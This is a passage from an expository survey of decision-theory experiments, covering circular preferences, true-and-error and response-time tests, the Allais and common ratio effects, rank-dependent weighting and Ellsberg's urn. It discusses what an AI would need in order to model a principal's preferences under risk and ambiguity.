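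The individual data are more convincing than the pooled ones. When different people's choices are pooled, a few people with circular preferences can hide among many whose preferences are transitive. The test also assumes that a person's answers are statistically independent, as if she drew a new ranking for every question. And someone who passes it may have a different ranking each time she answers, so her transitivity is saved at the expense of her stability. (Since participants could not say that they were undecided, some of the variation may come from forcing them to choose, which is the subject of a later section.)

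### Lotteries designed to cycle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, thought that earlier experiments had found few circles because researchers lacked a good way to construct choices that produce them. They based their own choices on a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959. Suppose a fund manager will reward a broker for choosing the portfolio that earns more than its rival. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it yields $5 million, and also when it yields $2 million and A yields $1 million. A broker who wants to win each comparison should therefore choose in a circle. One who used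 transitivity to infer from the first two comparisons that A is the better choice against C would pick the portfolio less likely to win.

Butler and Pogrebna used this to design sets of three lotteries, but offered no reward for beating a rival. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. They gave 100 Warwick students 11 such triples, including one control, asked about every pair twice, and paid them for a choice drawn at random. On average, 26.5% of the answers to each of the other ten triples formed a circle, compared with 6% for the control. The rate across those ten ranged from 18% to 59%, and was highest for the triple described above.

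The average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who tosses a coin for every answer produces a circle a quarter of the time. A person who draws a new ranking for each question, like Jim's adviser, can produce one up to a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). But 59% is well above both rates. The repeated answers are also evidence against carelessness. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student gave the same three answers to a triple both times, and 117 of those repeated patterns were circles. The 51 most consistent students produced more circles than the other 49, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6, although careless people should make more slips.

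Butler and Pogrebna also had the students rank all three lotteries at once. In the triple that produced the most circular choices, students chose Z over Y in 64.5% of direct comparisons. If each student had drawn on one mixture of rankings for both tasks, Y could have come first at most 35.5% of the time, but the students put it first 48.5% of the time. This rules out such a mixture. It does not prove that the preferences were circular, because people may rank options differently when a third one is present.

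### Separating errors from preferences

The triangle inequality, and therefore Regenwetter and colleagues' test, allows for changing preferences but not for mistakes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that one fixed ranking can produce the choice rates of Bob's adviser if he makes errors on 10% of the questions about each neighbouring pair and on 30% of the questions about the alumni center and the coffee shop. The exponential error model described earlier rules out these error rates, because under that model the two places furthest apart in utility are the hardest to confuse. He would choose the alumni center over the coffee shop about 99% of the time.

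Birnbaum does not think errors have to follow such a rule. His example is a person who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and chooses each half the time. Add a dollar to the Rome trip and she will always choose it over the plain Rome trip, but she will still choose it over Paris only half the time. The difference in utility is the same in both comparisons, yet the frequencies differ greatly. (This is the small-improvement pattern again, seen in frequencies.)

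The inequality can also hold when a person's preferences are circular. Imagine someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X on a third of occasions, has the reverse preferences on another third, and ranks X first, Y second and Z third on the rest. She chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. These frequencies satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are circular on most occasions.

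Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model, which estimates errors by asking the same question twice in a short session:

1. The model assumes that a person's true preferences do not change within the session, so if she gives two different answers to the same question, one of them is an error.
2. If she makes an error on a question with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Answers that differ 18% of the time therefore imply an error rate of 10%.
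3. A triple of options has three pairs, and asking about each pair twice gives 64 possible patterns of answers. The model fits their frequencies with a separate error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight possible true patterns, namely six rankings and two circles.
4. The experimenter fits the model again with the probabilities of the two circles set to zero. If the fit is significantly worse, some of the circles are real.

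When Birnbaum reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's data with this model, he found significant evidence of circles in 4 of the 11 triples. In those four, circles made up about 44% of the estimated true patterns. That figure is probably too high, because these were the triples with the most circles, and chance must have raised the number in some of them.

He then gave the same four triples to 24 students, in 30 sessions that took up to two hours in total, so that each student saw each pair 60 times. He excluded two who seemed to answer at random. Seven of the other 22 showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time. Three of them showed the circle expected of someone who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more, at estimated rates between 34% and 95%, and four showed the opposite circle, at rates between 8% and 33%. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern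 was a ranking. Across everyone and all four triples, circles made up 14% of the estimated patterns.

The older tests can miss circular preferences because they average choices over the whole experiment, as one of the seven students shows. For about 20 sessions this student usually gave transitive answers, though some were inconsistent. Practice made the student more consistent but less transitive, and in the last eight sessions the student gave the same circular answers to all four triples every time. Yet the student's choices, averaged over the experiment, satisfied the triangle inequality in all four triples and weak stochastic transitivity in three.

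The frequency of circles seems to depend heavily on the experiment. When 220 students answered the same four triples in two short blocks, the frequency estimated with the true-and-error model fell to about 3%, but remained statistically significant. Fewer repetitions may have given people less time to settle into a circular rule, but no experiment has tested this.

Birnbaum's experiment also gives a reason not to read too much into transitive answers. Five of the 22 students usually preferred the lottery with the smallest spread of prizes, a rule that produces a transitive ranking. But they applied it so uniformly that they violated dominance more than half the time, choosing options such as a sure $8 over a lottery that paid $10, $9 or $8. Two of them did so every time. An observer could fit an ordinal utility function to the five students' choices in the main experiment, but it probably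 would not describe what they wanted from the money.

### Representing a circle with a function of two options

If some people have circular preferences, theorists can still describe them mathematically. In 1974 Shafer showed how to replace the utility of one option, u(x), with a function of two, v(x, y), that measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. It is positive if she prefers x, negative if she prefers y, and changes sign when we swap the options. Some functions of this kind allow circles. An ordinary utility function is the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), which does not allow them because the three differences around any triple add up to zero.

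Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, supplies one. It assumes that a person compares what she gets with what she would have got from the other option, and that large differences count for more than their size. Suppose we draw a red, white or blue marble with equal chances, and three lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | €20 | €30 |
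| B | €20 | €30 | €10 |
| C | €30 | €10 | €20 |

Each lottery offers the same three prizes with the same chances, so a person who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. Suppose instead that she squares each difference, keeping its sign, and adds up the results. Against B, lottery A is €10 worse on red, €10 worse on white and €20 better on blue, which gives −100 − 100 + 400 = 200 in favour of A. Likewise, B beats C by 200, and C beats A by 200. If she uses the fund manager's criterion and counts only the colours on which each lottery wins, she gets the opposite circle, since B wins two colours against A, C wins two against B and A wins two against C. Most of the circles in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment ran in the direction that regret would suggest, by 19 percentage points to 7. However, they drew each lottery's prizes independently, which makes it less natural for people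 to imagine what they would have won with another lottery.

Birnbaum puts both rules in one formula by raising each difference to a power. A power above 1 gives regret, a power of exactly 1 gives expected utility, and a power near 0 gives the counting rule. Tversky's employer fits the same scheme if differences below a threshold count as nothing. *Intransitivity of Preferences* contains a theorem about all such rules, in which a person scores the difference on each feature and adds the scores. If options have at least three features, her preferences are transitive only if each score is proportional to the difference. Any other scoring produces a circle somewhere among the possible options, though an experimenter may find it hard to locate. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares the threshold rule with a simplified version of the additive one, and works out which parameter values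 of the simplified rule lead to circles.

A function of two options has some of the uses of a utility function, since it predicts which of two lotteries a person will take. But if the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an assistant can't use it to pick a best option among the three.

### Using response times to identify preferences

Birnbaum's model requires preferences to stay fixed during a session. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to build a test that does not depend on any particular model of errors. As above, v is a function of two options, and a person chooses x over y whenever v(x, y) plus random noise is positive. The noise can differ from pair to pair and can be asymmetric.

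A majority of choices does not settle what someone prefers, because the noise in those choices may be lopsided. Suppose the flat-hunter picks the central flat over the large one 14 times out of 20. Perhaps v is positive and she prefers the central flat. But if the noise usually pushes her slightly towards the central flat and occasionally very strongly towards the large one, v could still be negative.

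Response times can distinguish these cases, because people decide faster when a choice is easy, as psychologists have measured since the early twentieth century. If her 14 choices of the central flat were slow and her 6 choices of the large one were quick, the second explanation remains possible. But suppose that, whatever time limit we set, she chose the central flat within that limit at least as often as the large one. Faster choices correspond to totals further from zero, so totals above any given size were at least as common on the central side as on the large side. The average total is therefore on the central side or zero. Since noise averages out to zero, the average total is v, and we have learned the sign of v without assuming anything else about the shape of the noise.

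An experimenter then repeats the exercise for every pair around a possible circle. If the answers and their timing reveal that a person finds a at least as good as b, b at least as good as c, and c strictly better than a, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a revealed transitivity violation. A mixture of rankings cannot explain it. Jim's adviser, for instance, has a different set of distances each day, but her average distances to the three places are three numbers, which can always be put in order.

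Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments on choices between lotteries, by Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) and by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010). They begin with the raw rates at which choices violated weak stochastic transitivity and a rough division of decisions into fast and slow. A decision is fast if the participant's average time for it is below their median time for all decisions.

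| Average per participant | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Potential circles | 95 | 306 |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity | 19.53 (20.56%) | 47.19 (15.42%) |
| Violations in which every decision was fast | 10.62 (11.18%) | 42.59 (13.92%) |

If violations came mainly from people who were close to indifferent, most violations should include at least one slow decision. Fewer than half did in the first experiment, and fewer than a tenth in the second. Revealed violations meet a stricter standard than this rough division. Each one also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so the revealed rates cannot exceed 20.56% and 15.42%, respectively. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a substantial share of violations meets the stricter standard in both experiments, and say that this settles the debate.

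That is too strong, since the result depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. The link is well established on average but need not hold for every participant in a long session of repetitive choices. A bored participant may click quickly and inconsistently, and the method would treat those clicks as strong preferences. However, random clicking is unlikely to produce the circles that the method identifies most often. In these, people repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, until they give up a large amount of probability for a much larger prize and are back where they started. Tversky's participants did much the same in the other direction.

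### How the options are displayed

In 1969 Tversky also predicted when circles would appear. He distinguished two ways of choosing between options with several features. A person can evaluate each option as a whole and compare the totals, which always gives transitive preferences, or compare the options one feature at a time and combine the differences, which can give circles. He suggested that people would evaluate whole options when they see the options one after another, and compare feature by feature when they see the features one after another. His example was an election, where voters are more likely to judge each candidate as a whole if each gives a speech covering all the issues, and more likely to compare them issue by issue if the candidates debate one issue at a time.

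Three experiments in a July 2026 article now support him. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) presented each choice in a single display, to avoid effects of seeing the options in sequence, and used the analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some participants violated transitivity even by that standard, but people were much more transitive when the display made it easier to combine the features of each option. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, apparently an earlier account of the same experiments with student participants, reports that the same options produced more violations when the display grouped them by feature than by option. For the flat-hunter, grouping by feature would mean a table that lists all the rents, then all the floor areas, then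 all the commuting times, while grouping by option would mean a separate description of each flat.

One of the three experiments was a preregistered replication, which makes the effect less likely to be a fluke. Individuals differed widely, as they did in Birnbaum's experiment. The 2026 article also proposes two rules of thumb that predict particular circles, and reports that models built on them account well for the violations that occurred.

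## Experiments on risk and unknown probabilities

A person can rank every option, have no circular preferences, and still lack the cardinal utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Their theorem also requires independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries doesn't change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two problems in which he expected sensible people to violate this axiom.

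### Allais's two problems

In the first problem, a person chooses once between lotteries A and B and once between lotteries C and D. She draws one ticket out of a hundred and wins a prize that depends on the ticket and the lottery she chose. Prizes are in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
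| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, over B, which might leave them with nothing. But they also choose D over C, since both will probably pay nothing and D has the larger prize. No utility function u fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

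Preferring D to C means that 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the first inequality. The argument works for every u, so a strong dislike of risk cannot explain choosing A and D. A very cautious person should choose A and C, and a bold one B and D. In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. Economists call choosing A and D the Allais paradox or the common-consequence effect.

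The second problem is best known in a 1979 version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Lottery A is $3,000 for certain and B is an 80% chance of $4,000. C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000. In their experiment, 80% of people chose A over B, but 65% chose D over C. If we set u(0) at 0, choosing A over B implies that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Choosing D over C implies that 0.25u(3,000) < 0.2u(4,000), and multiplying by four gives the opposite inequality, u(3,000) < 0.8u(4,000). C is a one-in-four chance of getting A, and D is a one-in-four chance of getting B. The pattern is called the common ratio effect because the second pair scales down the chances in the first by the same ratio.

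The flat-hunter in the first section answered 80%, and the axiom implied that a 50% chance of the large flat was as good to her as a 40% chance of the central one. If she shows the common ratio effect, she will prefer the 40% chance, and an assistant that relied on her answer would choose wrongly for her.

### How often the patterns appear

Allais's problems were thought experiments, and experimenters have since run many versions of them. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 designs of the first problem in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and 143 designs of the second in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). For each design, they compared the number of people who chose A and D with the number who chose B and C, the pair that violates expected utility in the opposite direction.

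| Result | Allais paradox (81 designs) | Common ratio effect (143 designs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pattern | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| No systematic pattern | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reversed pattern | 19.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are shares of designs, and the share of people who violate expected utility varies widely between designs. Huck and Müller gave Allais's first problem to a representative sample of the Dutch population. When the top prize was an imaginary sum worth over $5 million, 49% of participants chose inconsistently. With a top prize of about $28, only 21% did so when the money was imaginary and 26% when it was real. Among students in a laboratory, the figures for the small prizes were 5% and 8%.

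Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The standard pattern is more likely when payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter describes the options as simple lists of probabilities. The way B divides its risk also matters. Allais moved eleven tickets from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to zero. When experimenters divide the moved tickets evenly between the top prize and zero, the pattern tends to reverse. In one such design, by Baillon and others, 56% of participants chose B and C and only 3% chose A and D.

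A reversal is a problem for theories built to explain the standard pattern, but it doesn't support expected utility. In Baillon's design, 59% of people made choices that no utility function fits.

### Noise or preference

Some of these violations could be errors by people who do maximize expected utility. Errors are especially likely to look like the common ratio effect, because C and D are closer in utility than A and B and so are easier to confuse. Suppose a woman's utility is 0 for nothing, 0.85 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. A is worth 0.85 to her and B 0.80, a difference of 0.05. C is worth 0.2125 and D 0.20, a difference of 0.0125. She should choose A and C. Under the exponential error model from the first section, with β = 20, she chooses A 73% of the time but C only 56% of the time. If her errors are independent, she chooses A and D 32% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. An experimenter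 would see about twice as many standard violations as reversed ones and might wrongly conclude that her preferences show the common ratio effect.

To avoid this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked people to name amounts of money. In the example above, they would ask which certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then which sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility implies the same sum both times. If errors make each answer too high as often as too low, they should cancel out over many answers. The researchers found no systematic common ratio preference among 900 online participants. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect even in those whose valuations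 did not reveal the preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that the errors need not cancel. If people make errors in judging utility, converting utility back into money distorts those errors. For example, if a man's utility is the square root of the amount he wins, an 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected utility of 50.6, the same as a certain $2,560. If he is equally likely to judge this utility 5 units too high or too low, he will answer either $3,091 or $2,079, which average $2,585. In the second question, the utility of the sum he names is multiplied by a quarter, so the same error of 5 moves the square root of his answer by 20. He answers $4,984 or $936, which average $2,960. His average answers differ by $375 even though he maximizes expected utility.

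This example exaggerates the effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. To explain that with this example, errors in the second question would have to be less than a quarter the size of those in the first. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that suitable errors could produce any pair of averages. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with averages, and also used a test based only on which of the two sums is larger more often. That test gives wrong results if a person's errors in the two questions are correlated in certain ways.

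Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test of choices. In the error model, noise can bring a person's choices closer to 50%, but it cannot push them past it. The woman above chose C 56% of the time, still a majority. They therefore count a common ratio effect only if at least half the choices favour A and at least half favour D, with a strict majority for one of them. The choice of criterion makes a large difference to the count, even on the same 143 designs:

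| What counts as a common ratio effect | Standard | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| More people choose A than choose C | 79% | not reported |
| People who choose A and D significantly outnumber those who choose B and C (Blavatskyy and colleagues) | 59.4% | 10.5% |
| The majority switches from A to D (Echenique and Tserenjigmid) | 41% | 7% |

By the strictest criterion, the choices McGranaghan and colleagues collected show the standard effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in 10%. Part of the difference from earlier experiments comes from the lotteries. Earlier experimenters mostly used sure sums between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payout, where people can easily be tempted to switch, while McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person with a common ratio preference choosing in all 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities from a grid.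 This person switched from A to D in only 10.5% of them, because in most combinations one option was clearly better. A rate of 10% is therefore compatible with a real effect. However, the simulated person never switched in the opposite direction, while the actual participants did so as often as they switched from A to D.

The strict test can also give a wrong result when it pools different people. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 mildly prefer A and C, 40 strongly prefer B and D, and all maximize expected utility with errors. The 60 choose A 95% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so about 57 people choose A. In the second choice, the differences in utility are a quarter as large. The 60 choose C 68% of the time and the 40 choose it 12% of the time, so about 46 people choose C. The majority switches from A to D, although nobody has the common ratio preference. McGranaghan and colleagues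 make this point in general terms in their later work.

Kahneman and Tversky's result, in which 80% chose A and 35% chose C, is harder to explain by noise. If everyone maximizes expected utility and chooses their preferred option at least half the time, the result is possible only if between 60% and 70% of people prefer A and C. The others, who prefer B and D, must wrongly choose A at least a third of the time and wrongly choose C at most an eighth of the time. They would have to make fewer errors between C and D, the harder comparison.

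Pooled data cannot show whether an individual has the preference, which is the question that matters for a principal. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) applied the response-time method described in the previous section to new data and concluded that both effects reflect real preferences. The doubt about inferring strength of preference from response speed applies here too. The evidence as a whole supports an effect that is real for some people and some lotteries, but smaller than the older experiments suggested.

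### Separating attitudes to risk from utility

The main theoretical response to Allais keeps the utility function and changes what people do with probabilities. In 1982 John Quiggin proposed what economists now call rank-dependent utility. Kahneman and Tversky adopted the idea in 1992 in the revised version of prospect theory, their descriptive theory of choice under risk, which also treats gains and losses differently. A person in these models has a weighting function w, which turns a probability into a number between 0 and 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. She ranks the outcomes from best to worst and proceeds as follows:

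1. The weight of the best outcome is w of its probability.
2. The weight of the next outcome is w of the probability of getting it or something better, minus w of the probability of getting something better.
3. She continues down to the worst outcome, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. She multiplies each utility by its weight and adds up the results.

With w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Using the typical curve that Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19, an 11% chance 0.20 and a 99% chance 0.91. Let the utilities of 0, 100 million and 500 million francs be 0, 0.8 and 1. The person then evaluates Allais's lotteries like this:

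| Lottery | With Kahneman and Tversky's weights | With plain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.19 × 1 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 0.8 = 0.766 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.812 |
| C | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.088 |
| D | 0.19 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 |

She chooses A and D. She gives a weight of 0.09 to the 1% risk of nothing in lottery B but only 0.01 to the step from a 10% to an 11% chance, so one percentage point matters nine times as much in the first choice as in the second. An AI that copied her utilities exactly and maximized expected utility would choose B and D, which is the wrong first choice for her because she prefers the certain money in A.

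The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a similar formula as an account of rational choice in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak interprets r as the person's attitude to risk, meaning how much she cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. If r(p) = p², the utilities above give A a value of 0.8, B 0.786, C 0.0097 and D 0.0100, so she again chooses A and D. But she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.01, while the previous person gave it 0.19. She would pay almost nothing for a lottery ticket and the previous person would pay a lot, so an AI cannot learn from Allais's problems alone which attitude its principal has.

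The two-part description also changes the meaning of the answers from which an AI might learn the utility. When the flat-hunter said that an 80% chance of the central flat was as good as the large flat, we gave the large flat a utility of 0.8. On Kahneman and Tversky's curve an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, so the large flat's utility would be 0.61. (A later section takes up methods of correcting for this.)

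A rank-dependent person still has a utility function in the loosest sense, because the formula gives every lottery a number and she prefers the lottery with the higher number. An AI could match that ranking if the options are whole lotteries. But she has no function on outcomes whose expected value predicts her choices. The AI therefore needs both u and w, and a definition of alignment that mentions only u is incomplete.

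Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that utility alone describes caution poorly in ordinary bets as well as in Allais's unusual lotteries. Suppose someone who maximizes expected utility over her total wealth would, at any level of wealth, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. She must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, and few people are that cautious. This follows because turning down the small bet means that a further dollar is worth at least one eleventh less to her once she is $210 richer. The reduction repeats with every further $210, so even an unlimited prize has a small total value. Weighting probabilities avoids this result. Kahneman and Tversky's curve gives an even chance a weight of about 0.42, so a person whose utility is a straight line would refuse the small bet but accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,400.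 Utility could also be defined over gains and losses instead of total wealth, but then the utility of a given level of wealth would change with a person's starting point.

### Testing the weights

Rank-dependent models explain people's choices in the classic problems, but experimenters chose those problems partly because they produce the effects. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of common ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42% of Allais experiments used Allais's. In Allais experiments with other probabilities, the effect was slightly reversed on average.

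They recruited 2,102 people online and used three linked questions, with 20 different combinations of probabilities. One example has these three choices:

- $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $35.
- A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.
- $27 for certain, or a lottery with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35.

The first two form a common ratio problem and the last two an Allais problem. The first and third test whether someone who prefers the sure $27 to the gamble on $35 also prefers it to the last lottery, a mixture that gives the $27 nine times out of ten and the gamble otherwise. They should, because the mixture's expected utility lies between those of the sure sum and the gamble.

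As in their earlier study, McGranaghan and colleagues relied mainly on valuations. Near the classic probabilities, they found both the common ratio effect and the Allais paradox, which weakens their 2024 result. But over much of the range, they found a small common ratio effect, a pronounced reversal of the Allais paradox, and a preference for mixtures. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory in its usual forms, predicts that combination. They propose a new model in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the average value of what they might win.

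The combination just described was the most common, but it accounted for only 15% of observations, and about half the variation in people's valuations reflected real differences between them. An AI that used the average person's weighting function would therefore be wrong about many principals.

### Whether the patterns need risk at all

The discussion so far assumes that weights describe how people feel about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this assumption by removing the risk. He paired lotteries with "mirrors", which have the same description but pay the lottery's average for certain. For example, the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50. A person with linear utility who gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 values the lottery at about $4.75. That valuation may be a matter of taste, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $2.50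 is a mistake.

Oprea found that people valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, often with equally strong anomalies. They appeared to weight probabilities where there were none, and to show loss aversion (counting losses more heavily than gains of the same size) where no loss was possible. People with stronger anomalies in mirrors also tended to have stronger ones in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth. He studied valuations rather than Allais's pairs of choices, but his results bear on those choices because probability weighting is the standard explanation for them.

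Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on comprehension questions about the instructions, and this group preferred plainly worse options at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. Random answers can imitate probability weighting, because people who answer at random will, on average, overvalue options worth almost nothing and undervalue those worth almost the maximum. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors at their average payout, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

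*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a separate test of how participants stated their valuations. In Oprea's set-up the prizes were in boxes, and 55% of people valued an option with 90 boxes of $25 less than one with 10 such boxes. The mirror anomalies came mainly from these people.

In a reply on the blog Data Colada, Oprea argues that removing the participants who made errors matters less than the critics suggest. The critics rely on medians, and a median can be correct even when the mistakes around it are skewed in one direction. He says the remaining mistakes about mirrors are still strongly skewed in the direction that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. In another reply, he says he did not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, but was asking what it describes.

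The critics have the better case on the size of the effect, because participants who understood the task treated mirrors and lotteries differently. But those participants were a small and selected group, only a quarter of the total, and some people surely do find lotteries hard to value. An AI that copied the weights of a confused principal would reproduce her confusion, and it is difficult to tell which principals are confused. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistakes in risky choices, one of which uses riskless counterparts as Oprea did, and found that the three methods identify different choices as mistakes.

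### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's lotteries have exact probabilities, but most decisions don't. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover those decisions. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, she acts as if she had a utility function, assigned a single probability to every event, and maximized expected utility. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets on an urn where people's choices seem to rule out such single probabilities.

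The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II, and IV to III. They like to know their chances, which are exactly one-third with bet I and two-thirds with bet IV. But if the person has a probability for each colour and wants the money, preferring I to II means that

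P(red) > P(black).

Preferring IV to III means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that

P(black) > P(red).

This holds whatever the size of the prize or the shape of the utility function. The structure is the same as in Allais's first problem, since yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair and so should not affect the choice. People who avoid the unknown chances in this way are ambiguity-averse.

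The share of people who are ambiguity-averse depends on how experimenters ask. Oechssler and Roomets reviewed some forty such experiments in 2015 and found that, on average, a little over half the participants were ambiguity-averse. Most of the rest were indifferent to ambiguity or liked it. In another 2015 review, Trautmann and van de Kuilen concluded that aversion is typical when people bet on moderately likely gains, as in Ellsberg's urn, but that many people seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or when they might lose money. Fox and Tversky reported in 1995 that the aversion largely disappeared when people valued a bet with known probabilities or one with unknown probabilities without seeing the other. Ellsberg's pattern is therefore common but far from universal, and it is partly an effect of comparison.

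### Worst-case beliefs

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known model of ambiguity aversion, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. In this model, a person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. She values each bet by its expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that bet, and chooses the bet with the highest value. Unlike the person in Bewley's model, she can compare any two bets, even when their ranking depends on which distribution is used, because each bet has a single worst-case value.

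To apply the model to the urn, let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0, and suppose that the person considers every number of black balls from 18 to 42 possible. The chances of black and of yellow then each lie between 0.20 and 0.47. Bet I is worth 0.33, and bet II is worth 0.20, its value with only 18 black balls. Bet III is worth 0.33 + 0.20 = 0.53, its value with only 18 yellow balls. Bet IV is worth 0.67 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. She therefore chooses I over II and IV over III, as Ellsberg predicted.

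No single probability distribution describes her beliefs. She acts as if the chance of black were 0.20 when she considers bet II, and as if the chance of yellow were 0.20 when she considers bet III, although the two chances must add up to 0.67. An observer who inferred her probabilities one bet at a time would get inconsistent numbers.

An experimenter can still find her cardinal utilities with the method from the first section, using a coin or a wheel with marked chances. When a lottery has known probabilities, every distribution in her set agrees on them, so she maximizes ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms accordingly keep independence when two bets are mixed with a certain outcome, but drop it when they are mixed with an uncertain bet, because mixing bets can cancel out the unknown proportion. For example, a coin toss that decides between a bet on black and a bet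 on yellow wins with a chance of exactly one-third.

So matching this person's utility function exactly would not be enough for an AI to bet for her. If it assumed that black and yellow were equally likely, it would be indifferent between I and II, and would take II as soon as the prize for black rose to $101, while she would still want I until that prize was much larger. The AI also needs her set of distributions and her worst-case rule, unless it has better information about the urn than she does.

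Maxmin assumes that people always consider the worst case, so it cannot describe those who like ambiguity, as many do when a gain is unlikely. One variant uses a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which allows for both attitudes but adds another parameter to measure. Maxmin also assumes that people obey expected utility when they know the probabilities, which rules out the Allais paradox. If someone shows both patterns, her answers to the coin and wheel questions would no longer reveal her utilities directly, because they would also depend on the weights she gives the probabilities.

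## Experiments that let people decline to choose

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to pick one of two options. Suppose the woman with two job offers has to do the same and picks the teaching post, T. She may prefer it to the law job, L, she may be indifferent, or she may be unable to rank them and have picked one because the question required it. Her answer is the same in each case. Repeating the question helps little, because someone who picks T on some days and L on others could be torn, indifferent or careless.

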